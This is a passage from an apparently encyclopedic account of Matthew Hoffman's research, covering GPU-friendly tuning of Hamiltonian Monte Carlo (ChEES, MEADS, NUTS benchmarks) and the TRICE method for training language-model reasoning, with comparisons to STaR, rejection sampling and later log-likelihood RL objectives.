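Setting w = 1 keeps the original parameter, which suits groups with plenty of data. Setting w = 0 measures the group's deviation from μ in units of τ, which removes the funnel when data are scarce. Their software learns a value between 0 and 1 for each parameter, so users don't have to rewrite the model by hand.

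### NUTS on parallel chips

At Google, Hoffman worked on probabilistic programming for the hardware that trains neural networks. He co-authored Edward2, a probabilistic programming language embedded in Google's TensorFlow software, and contributed to TensorFlow Probability, a library of distributions and inference algorithms. A graphics chip (GPU) can run many Markov chains at once, but groups of 32 or 64 threads must execute the same instruction together. HMC with a fixed number of steps suits this constraint well, but in NUTS path lengths differ between chains, so those with shorter paths must wait for the longest to finish.

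Dance, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Vectorized MCMC on Modern Accelerators*, measured how uneven the lengths can be. On a 100-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, about 95% of NUTS samples needed fewer than 20 leapfrog steps. But with 500 chains, there was about a 99% chance that at least one needed more than 1,000, so nearly every iteration took as long as the rare extreme case. NUTS also must track its partly built path, which takes time that HMC can spend on gradients.

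Alexey Radul, Hoffman and others responded in 2020 with automatic batching. Their system breaks a program into small blocks and records which block each chain has to run next. The chip then runs a block for all the chains that are ready for it, even if they have reached different points in their paths. A programmer can write NUTS for one chain and leave the batching to the system. Dance and colleagues point out that the blocks are very small, which can slow the program on software that runs every branch and discards the results it doesn't need. Their method divides NUTS into five larger blocks. With 100 chains on the mixture, it produced effective samples nearly ten times as fast as a standard implementation, though the gain was smaller with 500.

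Hoffman also worked on removing the branching altogether. In 2021 he, Radul and Pavel Sountsov published a scheme for tuning HMC in which all chains share one path length. During warm-up, it adjusts that length to maximize a quantity called ChEES:

¼ E[(‖θ′ − E[θ]‖² − ‖θ − E[θ]‖²)²].

ChEES measures how much the squared distance from the posterior mean changes in one iteration. The squared jump that Gelman had wanted to maximize can be misleading. If the mean is 0 and a chain alternates between 2 and −2, every jump is large, but the squared distance from the mean is always 4. The chain's average is correct, but its samples give no information about the variance. ChEES is zero for such a chain, so the scheme would change the path length.

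Running many chains also makes it easier to tune the step size, as long as the average does not hide a few stuck chains. The 2021 scheme uses the harmonic mean of the chains' acceptance rates, which is sensitive to small values. If 63 chains accept 80% of proposals and one accepts 1%, the ordinary mean is 79%, but the harmonic mean is 36%. The scheme therefore shortens the steps until the stuck chain can move.

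In 2022 Hoffman and Sountsov introduced MEADS, which tunes a variant of HMC that keeps part of its momentum between iterations. MEADS divides the chains into groups and sets each group's parameters from the current state of a neighbouring group. Ordinary adaptation changes the distribution a chain converges to, so it has to stop after warm-up, but MEADS can keep adapting throughout the run without this problem.

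Neither scheme was consistently better in Dance and colleagues' tests. MEADS produced about eight times as many effective samples per second as ChEES on a model of Google's share price, but ChEES produced 1.4 times as many as MEADS on credit data and almost four times as many on a third problem. On a predator–prey model, MEADS produced 1.5 effective samples per second, and there was no valid figure for ChEES.

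In the 64-chain credit-scoring test in their 2024 chapter, Sountsov and colleagues compared HMC with NUTS and also compared different kinds of hardware. They measured how well each sampler estimated one parameter, the overall scale of the coefficients.

| Hardware | Sampler | Time (seconds) | Effective samples | Effective samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | HMC | 2.4 | 24,041 | 10,017 |
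| GPU | NUTS | 4.3 | 16,005 | 3,731 |
| CPU, 28 cores | HMC | 27.0 | 24,131 | 894 |
| CPU, 28 cores | NUTS | 54.4 | 16,048 | 295 |

HMC was 2.7 times as efficient as NUTS on the GPU and 3.0 times as efficient on the CPU, so the benchmark does not show that GPUs put NUTS at a particular disadvantage. The leads were probably similar because both processors ran the same batched code, which made chains wait for one another. The authors call the benchmark unrealistic because the times exclude their hand-tuning of HMC. It shows what HMC could gain if automatic tuning worked as well as their hand-tuning did.

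The result also differs from the 2014 comparison, in which NUTS at least matched the best HMC settings. Hoffman and Gelman counted gradient evaluations, which took up nearly all the computing time in their tests. The 2024 figures are in seconds, so they include waiting and bookkeeping. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida list ChEES as available in TensorFlow Probability and in BlackJAX, a newer sampling library, but as of September 2026 Stan had neither ChEES nor MEADS.

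## TRICE: training language models to reason

Hoffman's 2017 paper *Learning Deep Latent Gaussian Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* was a forerunner of TRICE. Its image-generating networks turn unobserved random numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Training alternates between inferring the latent variables behind each image and adjusting the network to make the image more probable, so biased inference also biases the network. Hoffman used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to reduce that bias. MCMC also avoided "overpruning", in which variational training leaves some latent variables unused.

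TRICE ("Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization") applies the same approach to language models, with written reasoning in place of the random numbers. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) presented it at the NeurIPS conference in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. Hoffman and Du Phan contributed equally, and their names are in random order.

### The rationale as a latent variable

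Language models solve many problems more accurately when they write a rationale, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. Questions with correct answers are easy to find, but good rationales take a lot of work to write by hand. TRICE needs only the questions and answers, and treats the rationale as a latent variable. The idea came from a 2022 position paper by David Dohan and others that describes chains of language-model calls as probabilistic programs. Dohan and two of his co-authors also worked on TRICE.

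The probability that a model gives answer y to question x is a sum over every rationale z it might write:

p(y | x) = ∑ p(z | x) p(y | z, x).

This is a marginal likelihood, and TRICE maximizes the average of its logarithm over the training questions. In the main version the rationale ends with the answer, so p(y | z, x) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a model could write only four rationales for some question. Two of them reach the right answer and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, while the two that fail share the remaining 0.6. The marginal likelihood is 0.4, and the posterior gives the two successful rationales probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The gradient of the objective is

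∇ log p(y | x) = E[∇ log p(z | x)],

where the average is over the posterior. Training should therefore raise the log-probability of the first successful rationale with weight 3/4 and the second with weight 1/4. Real rationales are far too numerous to list, so TRICE samples from the posterior instead.

### One stored rationale per question

Before training, TRICE stores one rationale for each question. The prompt that produces it may include the correct answer as a hint. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

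1. Pick a minibatch of questions.
2. Have the current model write a new rationale for each one, without seeing the answer.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Adjust the model to make the stored rationales more probable, skipping any question that still has no correct rationale.

Steps 2 and 3 together are one move of a Markov chain. The standard probability of accepting a proposal z̃ in place of the stored z simplifies here to min{1, p(y | z̃, x) / p(y | z, x)}, which has no parameters to tune. If the stored rationale is correct, this probability is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one. Phan and colleagues also give a version for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing a summary from an outline. It always accepts a proposal that makes the desired output more probable and sometimes accepts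 one that makes it slightly less probable.

If the model solves a question 10% of the time, TRICE replaces that question's stored rationale about once in ten visits. Between replacements, it trains on a rationale that an earlier version of the model wrote, which biases the gradient. The bias should shrink as the model becomes more accurate or changes more slowly.

### Learning from wrong rationales

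The gradient estimate also depends on which rationales are sampled, and this noise remains even when the model answers nearly everything correctly. TRICE reduces the noise by subtracting a control variate, a random quantity that averages zero. This doesn't change the estimate's average, and it cancels noise if the control variate and the estimate tend to rise and fall together.

TRICE subtracts β∇ log p(z̃ | x), where z̃ is the new rationale and β is the success rate on the other questions in the minibatch. This term averages to zero because the probabilities of all rationales must add up to one, so they cannot all rise at once.

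With a success rate of 90%, a correct new rationale gets a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the new rationale is wrong, TRICE raises the probability of the stored one with full weight and lowers the probability of the wrong one with weight 0.9. As accuracy approaches 100%, the variance of the gradient falls to zero. With a success rate of 10%, a correct rationale gets weight 0.9, and TRICE lowers the probability of a wrong one with weight 0.1, because a weak model can fail in many ways and any one failure carries little information about how to succeed.

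This version can require two gradients per question, one for each rationale. To limit the extra computation, TRICE can process a random subset of the rationales, where those with larger weights are more likely to be chosen.

### Alternatives to TRICE

The closest earlier method was the self-taught reasoner, or STaR, which Eric Zelikman and others published in 2022. It also has a model write rationales and trains on those that reach the right answer. According to Phan and colleagues, its derivation starts from a different objective, the expected share of correct answers. The gradient of p(y | x) is

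∇ p(y | x) = p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x),

so each question's contribution to TRICE's gradient is multiplied by the model's success rate on it. Questions solved 90% and 10% of the time are weighted nine to one. The model may therefore give up on the hardest questions.

STaR also trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales, each the model's most likely attempt. Phan and colleagues found that their version of STaR memorized these sets. On 19 of the 27 tasks in one benchmark, its final training loss was below 0.01 per rationale, which means the model would reproduce a whole rationale word for word about 99% of the time. The model would then generate the same rationales in the next round and learn nothing new.

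Phan and colleagues also considered variational inference, but decided against it because it is difficult with discrete latent variables such as text. They tried reweighted wake-sleep, which trains a second model, the guide, to write rationales after seeing the answer. The method weights each correct rationale by the probability the main model gives it, divided by the probability the guide gives it. This ratio is a product over tokens (words or parts of words), and most of its factors are below one when the two models disagree. If a typical factor were 0.95, the weight would be 0.36 after 20 tokens and 0.006 after 100. The method therefore favored short rationales, and in some runs both models ended up writing nothing before the answer.

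Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide learned to write the reasoning the main model would have written without the hint and add the correct answer at the end. In one example, it calculated that a house flipper had lost $10,000 and then gave the correct answer, a profit of $70,000. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guide and the main model was 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer, so the hint had almost no effect on the reasoning.

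The last alternative was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several rationales per question and trains on the correct ones, without using a memory. Phan and colleagues used four per question and cut the minibatch to a quarter of its size to keep the computation equal.

### Results

The experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model from 2023. Both the model and the benchmarks are now old, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the methods. Phan and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and used prompt tuning, which adjusts a sequence of vectors placed before the question. These vectors started out as a few worked examples. In the "bootstrapped" version, the model itself had written the rationales in those examples.

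BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. In this experiment, most of them have 150 training and 100 test questions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with the model's most likely output (greedy decoding) before the slash and a majority vote over 40 samples after it.

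| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 / 62.1 | 53.5 / 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 / 65.3 | 77.9 / 87.0 |
| TRICE without control variate, bootstrapped | 67.8 / 68.0 | 72.8 / 81.5 |
| TRICE, bootstrapped | 72.8 / 73.1 | 74.7 / 82.3 |
| TRICE, starting from human-written rationales | 76.7 / 77.6 | 77.7 / 86.6 |
| Training on answers only, without rationales | 70.4 / – | 19.4 / – |
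| Training on human-written rationales | – | 58.6 / 73.8 |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both benchmarks. By the end of training, TRICE had found correct rationales for about 99% of the training questions in each benchmark, while STaR had found them for 92% on BIG-Bench Hard and 80% on GSM8K. This fits the explanation that STaR neglects hard questions, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

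On GSM8K, TRICE also did much better than training on human-written rationales. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitation puts more weight on how people phrase their reasoning than on the reasoning itself. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, bootstrapped TRICE was only 2.4 points ahead of a model that learned to answer without reasoning. About a third of the control variate's five-point gain there came from one task, a set of yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth, where accuracy rose from 51% to 99%.

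The rejection-sampling result on GSM8K contradicts the paper's summary, which lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperforms. The conference version by Phan and colleagues has the same figures and the same claim. Different starting prompts might explain part of the gap, because the paper does not specify whether rejection sampling on GSM8K started from human-written or bootstrapped rationales. If they were human-written, the fair comparison is 77.9% for rejection sampling against 77.7% for TRICE, a difference of about three test questions. If they were bootstrapped, rejection sampling scored 3.2 points higher, or about 42 questions. TRICE did reach high accuracy on the training questions much faster.

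On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues tried several learning rates for rejection sampling and chose one a tenth as large as TRICE's, because training was unstable at TRICE's rate. On BIG-Bench Hard they used the same initial rate for both methods, so rejection sampling's weaker results there may also partly reflect less tuning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

TRICE accepts any rationale that ends in the right answer, including one that reaches it by luck. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the length of Samantha's surname, which is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. If Bobbie's surname lost two letters, it would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's surname has ten and Samantha's has seven. The trained model counted five letters in "Grey", doubled that to ten and did not add back the two letters. The two mistakes cancelled, so the model still gave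 the correct answer of seven.

Phan and colleagues found such cases much more often on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple choice and a guess has a fair chance of being right. They note that these cases did not seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks. But they measured only whether answers were correct and did not formally evaluate the quality of the rationales. They also say their study was limited to one medium-sized model and to prompt tuning.

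In their statement on broader impacts, Hoffman and his co-authors say that rationales may help a motivated user judge whether an answer is reliable, but that many users may not read them critically and may take the mere presence of a rationale as evidence that the answer is true. They warn that rationales could do harm if they encourage such uncritical trust. They also warn that more capable models may serve malicious or unsafe purposes, and that training on unvetted questions and answers may introduce biases. These are the joint views of all ten authors, so they cannot be attributed to Hoffman in particular.

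### Later work on latent reasoning

Some later papers cite TRICE as "Hoffman et al.", probably because of the random author order. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) name TRICE as one of two inspirations for JEPO, a method for training models on problems whose answers software cannot easily check, such as mathematical proofs. The other, *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, also treats the chain of thought as a latent variable but trains a model to sample from the posterior directly.

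JEPO rewards a rationale by how probable it makes the reference answer, so nobody has to mark the model's answer right or wrong. Its simplest form maximizes the average of log p(y | z, x) over sampled rationales, which is a lower bound on TRICE's objective. The bound can be loose. If two rationales give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the logarithm of their average is −0.8, but the average of their logarithms is −3.5. JEPO's second form therefore averages the probabilities of several rationales before taking the logarithm. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Tang and colleagues found JEPO as effective as reinforcement learning. On proofs, it gave held-out reference solutions higher probability than ordinary supervised training did.

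Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, applied the idea at an earlier stage of training. They had a model infer the unwritten thoughts behind ordinary web text, then trained it on the text and thoughts together. A model with about a billion parameters improved over at least three rounds of this process. They cite TRICE as related work but group it with variational methods, which Phan and colleagues had rejected.

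Other work has returned to variational inference. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) combines it with reinforcement learning for questions without checkable answers. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for "latent reasoning" in a different sense, where vectors inside the model replace the written steps. Those vectors are continuous, so the difficulty with discrete text does not arise. TRICE's rationales are called latent only because the training data do not contain them, and the model writes them out as readable text.

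### Reinforcement learning and the logarithm

By late 2025, reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers had become the standard way to train language models to reason, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). The dominant algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Like STaR, the basic form of this training maximizes the expected share of correct answers.

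*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm instead, the same objective as TRICE's. Its starting point is the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …,

where p is the model's success rate on a question. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The proposed method, MaxRL, samples N attempts and averages the gradients of the correct ones, which adds up the first N terms. This is much like the rejection sampling that did so well against TRICE on GSM8K.

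Davis and Recht (2025), who do not cite TRICE, had already shown in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that rejection sampling approximately maximizes log p and that GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of √p. The objectives differ in how strongly they weight hard questions. The table shows the factor by which each multiplies the gradient of p.

| Objective | Solved 10% of the time | Solved 50% | Solved 90% |
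|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correctness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO (idealized) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Average over the correct attempts among four | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Log-probability, as in TRICE | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm. If a model can learn to answer every question correctly, all these objectives have the same best solution, and they expect the best objective to vary from task to task. They also point out that maximizing log p is true maximum likelihood only if each question has a single correct answer.

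Their argument allows for differences during training and for models that cannot solve everything. MaxRL did at least as well as GRPO in every setting tested, and on mathematics problems it used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently. But *RL2ML* (2026) argues that the logarithm may not be the best target when a model gets only a few attempts per question. It proposes a family of objectives that runs from expected correctness to the logarithm and on to objectives that weight hard questions even more heavily.

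Another way to help with hard questions is to change how many attempts each one gets. TRICE samples one new rationale every time a question comes up, however hard it is. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the latent-variable view, but varies the number of samples by question to reduce gradient noise.
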